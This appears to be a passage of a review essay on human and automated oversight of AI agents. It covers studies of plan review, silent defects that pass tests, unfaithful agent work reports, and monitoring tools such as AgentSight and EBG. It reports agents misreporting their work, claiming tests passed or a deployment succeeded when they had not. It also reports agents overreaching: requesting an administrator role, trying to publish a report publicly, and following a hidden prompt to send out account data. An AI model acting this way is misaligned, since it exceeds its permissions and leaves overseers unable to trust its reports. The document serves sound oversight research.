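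They report the results as Hedges' g, a measure of how large a difference is relative to the normal variation between results. To calculate it, one subtracts one group's average from the other's and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around their average. A correction then shrinks the figure slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it. For two separate groups of n₁ and n₂ results, the formula is approximately:

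g = (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In one comparison, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary display and 230 seconds with the new one. The 41-second difference, divided by a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, is 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The effect size is negative (−0.65) because the new display took less time.

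| Outcome | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people correctly found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements, all tasks | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence in a wrong answer they accepted (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Counts calculated from the published averages show that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary display and the same number with the new one, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors. It also left them more confident about the errors they missed. The rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% comes entirely from correct answers, two of which participants rejected with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

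The samples are too small to show how large these effects are. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and across all tasks the saving was smaller (g of −0.29). The interval for the increase in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Both calculations treat each judgement as independent, but the same 12 people made them all, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

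Still, a rise in confidence would be plausible. The researchers filled in the list by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick for it. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere in the process. These checks may have made them feel that they had verified the whole answer.

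Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. People are unlikely to make that effort in everyday use. The tasks in the last two studies were questions to research, so a missed error meant a wrong answer. These studies didn't test whether people reading a trace would notice a harmful side effect, such as the customer file in the shop example.

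### Defects that pass the checks

Someone who doesn't have time to follow an agent's steps can test the result instead. This is normal practice in software, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. But a test only covers the cases its author thought of.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it introduced a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

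Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The paper reports that they readily identified the visible failures but gives no rate for comparison. That rate would mean little, because participants couldn't move on until the checks passed.

The results varied widely between tasks. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. They fixed only 8% (one in twelve) in a class-scheduling task, where one extra character (`<=` instead of `<`) made the code wrongly merge classes that ran back to back. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

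On average, participants were only slightly more confident that the code met all the requirements when they had fixed the defect than when it remained. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

This wasn't because people didn't check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks:

| How far the participant got | Number of tasks |
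|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects by other routes. The most common failure came early. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, and never made one relevant to the defect. In the billing task, general checks would not have revealed anything. Participants had to think of testing whether a charge followed by an equal refund left a balance of zero. In five tasks, the participant had evidence of the defect on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

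Programming skill seemed to help people fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people apparently don't get better at checking agents just by using them a lot.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The difference partly reflects the time the repair took, so it doesn't show that five more minutes is enough to find the defect. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. An observer who measured oversight by activity would have judged them less engaged on those tasks.

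After three tasks, participants were shown how their solutions had done. In the second half of the study, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but they chose better what to check. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference could easily be due to who they were. If this pattern holds up, good agents will be harder to oversee because they can work correctly for long stretches between failures. Passi and Singh similarly argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

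The tasks were short, and the defects could not hurt anyone. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. On the other hand, real code is far longer than a single function, and the person checking it usually isn't expecting a planted defect.

### How developers follow agents at work

Many developers don't try to follow an agent's sequence of actions in their daily work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. These developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. A few watched for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

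The researchers suspect this is because the developers gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to review afterwards. Stepping in midway often didn't help either. One developer found that a corrected agent didn't get back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Even afterwards, the developers relied on shortcuts. Several took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, an assumption that often failed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Some treated the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, and others skimmed its summaries. One said they glanced over the work and were satisfied that the agent had done the right thing "based on what it said". This only checks whether the agent's account is consistent with itself, and the log of the pizza order was consistent too.

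Developers were also more trusting where they knew less. One had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and the code looked fine to them, but they admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go. Another gave the same request to two agents and had more confidence in the answer when both agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but Zhu and Cai warn that systems with the same training data, tools or sources can make the same mistakes.

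One exception was a developer who read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. This kind of review takes a lot of work, and developers have to review the whole result again after each fix they request, because the agent may have changed other things too.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair, but the study relies on developers' own accounts of their habits, so it can't measure how many errors they miss by taking the shortcuts.

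### Right answers by the wrong route

Scientists have a stronger reason to care about an agent's steps, because a result counts as evidence only if the method behind it is sound. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, carry out ordinary analyses. The laboratory's team examines the agents' outputs, traces and logs after each run rather than watching them work. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

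One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light that went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average the results across all the flies. Its figures passed the check because they fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the problem only when they looked at how the agent had produced the figures. It had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group, and by chance that fly moved at close to the group's average speed.

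In the Microsoft studies, people accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. Here the answer was right, which made it hard to notice that the process was unsound and would probably have failed on the next set of flies. People can therefore miss errors when they check only the steps or only the result, and for most tasks they don't have time to check both in full.

The laboratory's lead researcher on the project, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a way to reduce the work. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. He could see this at a glance, without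 reading any of the agent's log.

Passi and Singh recommend that companies design displays on the same principle, showing only the few signs a person needs to recognise a failure in time to act. This is good advice, but it takes someone like Ryo to know which signs matter, and a sign that reveals one error may not reveal another. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another language common in science, numbers it 1. An agent that passes data from one to the other without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible. Each program handles its own numbering correctly, so a person who inspected either step alone would find nothing wrong. To find the error, someone has to suspect the mismatch and compare the labels with the video frame by frame.

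## What changes when people review a plan

Reviewing a plan lets a person object before the agent has changed anything. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely, which may well be true, though the two percentages can't prove it.

### Why people reject more plans

A rejection rate depends on how many proposals are bad as well as on how carefully people read them. If a share *b* of proposals is bad, and people reject a share *r* of the bad ones and a share *f* of the good ones, then:

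rejection rate = b × r + (1 − b) × f

Suppose people never reject a good proposal (f = 0) and catch half of the bad ones (r = 0.5), whether they are reading plans or commands. If 78% of plans and 6% of commands needed changes, people would reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts, matching both of Anthropic's figures even though they reviewed each with equal care.

Most plans may need changes. A plan covers a whole task, so it contains many decisions, and the agent writes it when it knows least about what the user wants. People may also ask for plans mainly when the task is difficult. xAI's *Plan Mode*, a guide to the company's coding agent, recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises users to skip it for renames and obvious bug fixes. If Claude Code's users do the same, their plans are for the tasks where an agent is most likely to guess wrong.

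A user may also reject a plan in order to improve it. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a guide to Claude Code, a user who receives a finished plan has four options. Three approve it, and the fourth, "keep planning", sends the user's comments back for another round. A user who wants to change only one step out of ten would choose "keep planning". Anthropic doesn't define what it counts as a rejection, but if it counts these requests, much of the 39% could be ordinary editing. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked on plans this way often enough that the researchers list "co-planning" as a separate form of oversight.

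People may also read plans more carefully only because they see fewer of them. A task may have one or two plans and dozens of permission prompts, so people have less reason to tire of plans. If so, a product that asked people to approve a new plan every few minutes might lose this advantage.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish behavioural oversight, the visible effort to check an agent's work, from effective oversight, which requires the person to find and fix the error. A high rejection rate is evidence of behavioural oversight. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands measured something close to effective oversight, but the company reports no such test for plans.

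### Fewer problematic actions, but little help in correcting them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied what happens after people review a plan. They had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person had to be involved. They recorded how often the agent took a problematic action and how often the person successfully stepped in once such an action was visible.

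Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants did not become correspondingly better at correcting the ones that remained. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The strategies differed most clearly in how much participants trusted the agent, and these differences depended on the context.

The result makes sense because people review a plan before the agent acts. Objecting to a plan changes what the agent will try to do, so some problematic actions never come up. Once the run starts, people are again watching clicks and pages, and they can't tell from the plan which click matters. Interviews and comments in the study fit this explanation. Whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had, but also on whether they could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement.

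There may also be a statistical reason. Plan review removes the problems that people can see in a plan, and these are probably also the easier ones to notice during the run, so the harder ones remain. In the following invented example, people correct 80% of obvious problems and 30% of hidden ones, with or without a plan.

| | No plan review | Plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious problems that occur | 60 | 10 |
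| Hidden problems that occur | 40 | 40 |
| Problems people correct during the run | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Problems left uncorrected | 40 | 30 |

The correction rate falls from 60% to 40% even though nobody has become worse at correcting problems, and fewer problems get through overall. A designer who looked only at the correction rate would conclude that plans make people careless. Chen and colleagues report an association in a fairly small group, and either explanation, or both, could account for it.

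### Trust in plans that look right

Taking part in planning might help people learn when to trust an agent. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online, who used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half of them could edit the assistant's plan before it started. Independently of that, about half could approve, correct or replace each action as the assistant worked. Three tasks came with a correct plan and three with a flawed one.

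Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. The table covers the 63 people who could not change the plan or the actions. For the flawed plans, the share who trusted them is 100% minus the published share who did not.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency, twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
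| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while success ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan failed every time because it put two transactions into one step, and the assistant, which could take only one action per step, skipped one of them. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet almost nine in ten people trusted the plan. He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the plans because the plans were tidily structured, covered most of what the user had asked for, and looked complete. In the Magentic-UI experiments, people accepted wrong answers from a flowchart for much the same reason.

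The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was fine, but the assistant then usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have seen this in the plan. Under the paper's measure of justified trust, people were right if they trusted a perfect plan, whatever happened afterwards, and wrong if they trusted a flawed plan that worked. By this measure, trust in the plan was justified about half the time, whether or not people could edit it. A separate measure of trust in the results of the run also showed no benefit from involvement.

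Editing did little to improve the plans. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. In the currency task, this raised the success rate only from 0% to between 10% and 13%, so most people didn't fix the step that made the plan fail. People also damaged some correct plans. When the assistant ran by itself, the alarm task succeeded in 75% of cases after editing, compared with 95% without it. One participant found the planning really challenging and mostly kept the default plans because they looked fine.

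People who took part in planning were less confident in the plan, but this didn't help them tell good plans from bad ones, and the work was more demanding. Involvement during the run was more useful in the trip task, where people could see the chosen itinerary and object to it, and the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, involvement during the run made no consistent difference.

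These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions. The assistant in *Plan-Then-Execute* ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than those in use by 2026, and required plans in an unusually rigid format. Participants also had little at stake, since a good plan or a correct result earned a bonus of five pence. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents. The finding that people trust a clear, complete-looking plan regardless of its quality probably still holds, because newer models also write more convincing plans.

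### Taking part in each step

A different approach keeps the person involved throughout. Pista, the spreadsheet agent described in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, first shows an overview of what it intends to do and an editable list of decisions, such as how to treat missing values. It then stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations because people in an earlier trial found very small steps tiresome and very large ones hard to check.

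At each stop, the user sees an explanation of the step, the formula, and the cells it reads and writes. They can ask a question about the step or correct it without restarting the task. A correction that affects later steps creates a new branch, and the original remains available for comparison. Fifteen of the 16 participants used the branches.

Participants understood more of what Pista had done. When they explained the agent's work afterwards, their accounts contained an average of 4.4 distinct points about its steps, formulas or reasons, compared with 2.9 for the ordinary agent. They also wrote corrections less than half as long. But the effect on the finished spreadsheets was slight:

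| Outcome per session | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues found | 2.12 | 1.75 |

The count of issues includes some that the tool flagged itself, so the increase is not entirely due to users noticing more. Participants also trusted Pista more, and one said this trust made them feel less need to be thorough. That reaction is worrying because there was almost no gain in correct results.

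The paper argues for participation over better review afterwards, but the small sample and the choice of comparison both weaken that argument. The ordinary agent applied its changes directly and then wrote a summary, so participants compared step-by-step involvement with a rather poor form of later review. They did not try a good display of the finished work, or a plan on its own. Pista's benefit may have come from showing the formulas and cell ranges, which a display at the end could also show.

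There is better evidence that stopping an agent partway saves time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that weighs benefits and drawbacks to decide when an agent should ask for confirmation. In the study, 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. With intermediate stops, tasks took about 14% less time than when people confirmed only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate stops. An early check saves work because the agent hasn't yet taken more steps that depend on the mistake. But if a step permanently deletes something, the check has to come before that step, even when the timing is inconvenient.

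### Errors that a plan doesn't contain

Some errors arise only after the person has approved the plan. Even a perfect reader would miss them.

The most common error when the plan is right is probably a wrong value in one of the assistant's calls. A study by He and colleagues examined 717 cases in which the assistant had a perfect plan, and the result was still wrong in 235. In about half of these failures (48.9%), the assistant chose the right operations but gave at least one of them a wrong value. Nearly all the others came from invalid calls, which stronger models make less often. A valid call with a wrong value is more dangerous because the software runs it without reporting an error.

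In a case Anthropic describes from its own staff's use of Claude Code, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked the call. A plan step such as "give the reporting tool access to billing" would have been accurate whether the role was read-only or administrative, since the role's name appears only in the call.

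A plan can also become outdated while the agent works. *EnvOS* (2026) tests computer-use agents on tasks in which something changes partway through. In one experiment, a new version silently replaced a record that the agent was relying on. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, did ten pairs of runs. The final review page showed the current record again in only one run of each pair. The agent succeeded in all ten of those runs and in none of the others. If the display made no difference, the chance of all ten pairs differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.002.

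That experiment tested an agent, but a person who has approved a plan is in a similar position. They approved it based on the state of the system when they read it, and nothing prompts them to look again. In a related experiment, the agent received a notice that something had changed. In all seven successful runs, it went back to the authoritative page before choosing, and in the one unsuccessful run it didn't. A person who is prompted late probably also needs to see the current facts, since a reminder of what they approved earlier would only repeat the old ones.

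Finally, an agent may depart from its plan when a step fails. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent had a harmless plan to share a report. When it couldn't upload the report to an internal drive, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which would have leaked it. Agents improvise when something unexpected happens, so reviewers learn least from a plan about the moments when the agent's judgement matters most.

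Products can make this worse by letting a person approve a plan and reduce later review with a single click. Of Claude Code's three approval options, one starts auto mode, one accepts file edits in advance, and only one has the person review each edit. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which proposes a framework for deploying such agents, recommends both a preview of the plan and a separate confirmation for any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

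### What control-room displays showed

Designers of control rooms faced a similar choice decades earlier. Operators of power stations and chemical plants traditionally saw the state of individual parts, such as pump settings and valve positions, and had to work out what these meant for the plant as a whole. In the 1980s Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø laboratory, proposed describing a plant at five levels, which he called the abstraction hierarchy. For a small plant that heats and delivers water, they might look like this:

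| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Deliver enough water at 40°C |
| Abstract function | Balance the water and energy going in and out |
| Generalised function | Pump, store and heat water |
| Physical function | Pump on, valve half open, heater at setting 6 |
| Physical form | Where each part is and what it looks like |

Operators move up the table to find out why something is happening and down to find out how. For example, a valve is half open because the reservoir needs water, and the reservoir needs water because customers are using it. Rasmussen thought operators needed to move between levels to deal with faults nobody had foreseen, since no prepared procedure would cover them.

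Kim Vicente, an engineer who worked with Rasmussen on display design, tested this with colleagues on a simulated plant called DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation). Two streams of water feed two reservoirs, and the operator sets pumps, valves and heaters to deliver water at the required rates and temperatures. One display showed the physical state of the components and the outputs the operator had to control. The other also showed the functions the components served, including the flows of water and energy and whether these balanced.

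In the longest of these studies, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had six people run DURESS for about an hour each weekday over six months. On routine runs, average times were similar with both displays, but people using the display that showed only physical information occasionally took much longer than usual, even after months of practice. The benefit of the functional information was clearer when equipment failed. If a reservoir leaks, for example, a list of settings looks normal because every valve and pump is at its proper setting. But a display of the water balance shows more water going in than coming out without the level rising, which points to a leak.

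The researchers also found that functional information led to a deeper understanding of the plant only in people who reflected on what the display showed. Others could learn to use the display by its surface features. With only three people per display, individual differences could have affected the results substantially. The functional display also drew the relationships as diagrams, so the studies don't fully separate the value of the extra information from the value of drawing it well.

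### Showing the purpose and the command together

A permission prompt that shows a raw command resembles the physical display, because it gives the operation and leaves the reader to work out the purpose. A plan gives the purpose but leaves out the specific operations. The DURESS results favour a display that includes both levels, so they support adding the purpose to a command, but they don't support replacing the commands with a plan.

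He and colleagues similarly suggest showing the predicted action next to each step while the user is still editing the plan. In the currency task, the user would then have seen one transaction next to a step that called for two. In the billing case, a project manager could likewise spot the mismatch between "Read-only access to billing" and a role named `Administrator`, though she might accept either line if she saw it alone.

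This isn't always possible in advance. An agent that has to find a file before editing it can't fill in the file's name when it writes the plan. For such steps, the software would have to show the relevant part of the plan beside the command just before it runs. It could also mark commands that don't belong to any approved step, such as the upload to a public site. This would address the weakness that Chen and colleagues found, because it would show people when their judgement was needed.

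In DURESS, the simulation calculated the water balance from the actual flows, so the functional information could contradict the operator's assumptions. But an agent usually states the purpose of its own command. In the branch deletion, an agent that thought the branches were its own would write "delete my old branches" beside the command. That description would agree with the command, so the reviewer would have no more reason to object than if they had seen the command alone.

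## Descriptions built from what the system recorded

A person can catch an agent's mistake from a description only if the description draws on a source other than the agent. Such sources include a second model, which can write an explanation, and the records kept by the operating system and outside services. The table gives invented examples of what each source might provide for the branch deletion.

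| Source | Possible description | What it can get wrong or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | "Removed three old branches" | Repeats the agent's own mistakes, and may claim steps that never happened |
| A second model's explanation | "Deletes three branches from the remote server" | May misread the command, and lacks any fact the model wasn't given |
| The operating system's record | `git` started with these arguments and connected to the server | Has no purpose, and stops where the server's work begins |
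| The server's log | One account deleted three branches at 14:05 | Doesn't show why, or whether a person or an agent did it |

The server's log is the record closest to the effect, but it could list the user instead of the agent as the one who deleted the branches. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), Claude Code connects to outside services under the user's identity.

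### What agents report about their own work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents wrote in real sessions with the conversation and tool records that came before them. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the evidence, and 57 reports had three or more such claims.

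The researchers separately examined 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the proposed change the user was waiting for hadn't been updated. In another, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the older version.

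These reports are hard to doubt because most of what they contain is true. For example, the tests did pass and the push did succeed. The 339 claims include only those that users noticed, so the errors nobody caught may look different.

Reports also leave out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,115 sessions from the same public collection, SWE-chat, and found that the final report referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. A summary has to omit most actions, so the low share isn't a fault in itself, but the actions that matter most are rare. About one action in 310 matched a pattern for hard-to-reverse commands, such as forced pushes and recursive deletes, and the study didn't measure how often the reports mentioned those.

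Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the original plan. They reduced the plan, the log of actions and the report to sequences of six action types, such as read, write and execute. They then calculated how much of the report fits inside each of the other two:

C(report, X) = longest common subsequence of report and X ÷ length of report

repair index = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

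Suppose the plan was to read, write and execute (to run the tests), but the agent read, wrote, read and wrote again, and never ran the tests. If its report implies write, execute, both steps match the plan (2/2) but only the write matches the log (1/2), so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive index means the report resembles the plan more than what the agent did.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero, so reports had no general tendency to follow the plan. But the index rose as the work departed further from the plan (a correlation of 0.55). Some of this correlation may come from how the index is calculated, because a log that doesn't contain the planned steps in order is also less likely to contain the report's steps in order. The researchers controlled for sequence length, which only partly addresses this problem.

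The hand-checked examples are easier to interpret. One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched through the test files without running them. Another included the claim that a pull request (a proposed change for others to review) had been created, but the log contained only commands for inspecting an automated build. Someone who approved a plan to run the tests and then read that they passed would have no reason to look further.

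### Checking the account with a second model

A second model can compare a report with the record, and it can do this well when told what to look for. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and gave it a checklist based on the errors they had found. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When given only the request "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", the same model flagged 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The checklist and the test reports came from the same collection, so the detector may do less well on other reports.

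Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, to decide whether the log supported claims that simple text matching couldn't settle. In a sample of 99, the model accepted 67% of the claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. It wrongly accepted 37 claims and wrongly rejected 7. Because of these errors, the researchers rightly drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

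The two results aren't directly comparable because the models, instructions and claims all differed. But a lenient checker could do harm, because users will probably trust a report more if they see that a second system has confirmed it.

Models can also miss things that exist. Soldani checked the handbook's claims against Anthropic's original documentation and found that an automated summary had wrongly described three Claude Code features as non-existent.

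Models seem more reliable at naming the type of action an agent is taking. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines 10 actions, such as planning and executing, divided into 120 finer categories. A model and a human coder labeled the 10 actions with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.185 for the claim checks above. However, this test used only 20 sentences from research papers. The labels are also too general for judging harm, because "executing" describes both running a test and wiping a disk.

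### From the agent's messages to system events

Both kinds of checker depend on the record they receive, which usually comes from the agent's own software. That software records the tool call and its result, but not the other programs that a shell command can start. If an agent runs `python3 setup.py`, the record contains that line and whatever the script prints, but not the dozens of files the script may open or the other machines it may contact.

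The operating system handles all of those events but doesn't record why they happen. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap between an agent's intent and its low-level actions. In its example, an agent is tidying up code when a malicious web page causes it to insert a backdoor. The agent's software records that a script ran successfully, the system monitor records that a program wrote to a file, and neither record looks wrong on its own.

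Their tool, AgentSight, collects both kinds of record using eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs must go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network. eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to such events, after the kernel checks that each one will finish and won't corrupt memory. AgentSight works without any changes to the agent.

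AgentSight captures the messages between the agent and its model by attaching to the encryption library, where the text is readable just before encryption and just after decryption. In the kernel, it records events such as new programs, opened files and network connections. A filter discards everything that doesn't come from the agent or a program it started. AgentSight then uses three signals to link events to messages:

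- Process lineage traces each program back to the one that started it. If `setup.py` launches a program that reads a password file, the trail leads back to the agent.
- Timing links a model's message to events that follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching looks for file names, web addresses or commands that appear both in the message and in the event.

The paper claims that these signals together "definitively establish" cause, which is too strong. Lineage shows which agent was responsible but not which message. Timing can mislead when several commands run at once, and argument matching doesn't help when a script touches a file that isn't named in the message.

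Finally, a second model reads the combined record and writes an assessment with a confidence score. In one test, a program's build instructions directed the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. The test shows that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm rate. In two other demonstrations, AgentSight revealed an agent repeating the same failed search and six agents blocking one another's access to files.

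The researchers also timed Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs each way:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The claimed overhead of less than 3% is the average of these. With so few runs, a difference of a second or so could reflect how quickly the model answered, but the true overhead is probably low. The paper gives no figure for the overhead of the second model's analysis.

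AgentSight would be most useful for commands like `python3 setup.py`, where you can't tell what they do from their text. For the branch deletion, it would add little beyond the command, since the damage happens on the server. It also observes events as they occur, so it can explain a leak but may not prevent it.

An agent's own software can make it more certain which instruction led to an action. According to Soldani, Claude Code can export its activity records through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data, and every event includes the identifier of the prompt that led to it. Investigators then don't have to infer the link from timing, although the records may still miss programs started by a shell command.

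### Organising the record into a graph

A complete record can still be too long to use. AgentSight's demonstration with six agents produced 3,153 events even after merging. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), which arranges a record so that a monitor, here a second model, can find the decisions a user should check. For the branch deletion, it would work as follows:

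1. The software divides the record into evidence units. Each paragraph the agent wrote is one unit, and each tool call forms a unit with its result. Every unit keeps its original text, its position and an identifier.
2. It groups the units into behaviours, which consist of a demand, the agent's actions and its response. The demand is "clean up old branches", the actions are the listing and the deletion, and the response is the agent's claim that it removed three old branches.
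3. It groups behaviours from the same task into a scope. If the user also asked for a bug fix, that work gets its own scope, even if the agent switched back and forth between the two.
4. It connects scopes with relations, which show the order of the tasks and any explicit reference from one task to an earlier one.
5. It gives the monitor a view of the scopes with their original evidence, and labels the latest one "Current" and the others "History".

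A builder F turns the record X into a graph, G = F(X). A presenter P combines the graph with the task requirements Q to produce the view, V = P(G, Q). The monitor M uses the requirements and the view to produce the findings, Ŷ = M(Q, V). F and P follow fixed rules and don't use a language model to describe the work, so every statement in the view comes from the record.

EBG can also organise a repository's code. Each behaviour then consists of a condition, an operation and a result, such as a check for a missing value, the step that fills it in and the number returned. The scopes are functions and similar units of code, and the relations show which functions call others or pass data to them. The monitor chooses files from a ranked list. The software then finds the functions in those files that match the task document and adds everything directly linked to them.

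The view would put the user's request to "clean up old branches" beside a command that deletes from the server, so the monitor could notice that the user never mentioned the server. But the view's "evidence" includes the agent's own statements, which is why some automated reviewers are never shown the agent's prose. The view would also repeat any errors in the record, such as the log entry for an item that wasn't in the shopping cart.

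### Testing models as monitors

Sun and colleagues tested EBG on their own benchmark, AgentMonBench, which has three subsets of 100 examples each. For SpecGAP, they deleted 484 rules from task documents, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer covered. For SilentSwap, they changed five documented behaviours in each repository in ways that existing tests didn't detect, such as scoring answers by similar meaning instead of an exact match. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions from SWE-chat, cut off just before the user objected, and the monitor had to identify the decision that prompted the objection.

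The table shows scores without and with the graph, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two score columns measure how well the monitor located the relevant code. The last two are for FeedbackTrace. The third shows the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence, and the fourth shows how closely its description of the decision matched the reference, as judged by two other models.

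| Monitor | SpecGAP, code | SilentSwap, code | FeedbackTrace, evidence | FeedbackTrace, decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.305 → 0.418 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.309 → 0.462 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
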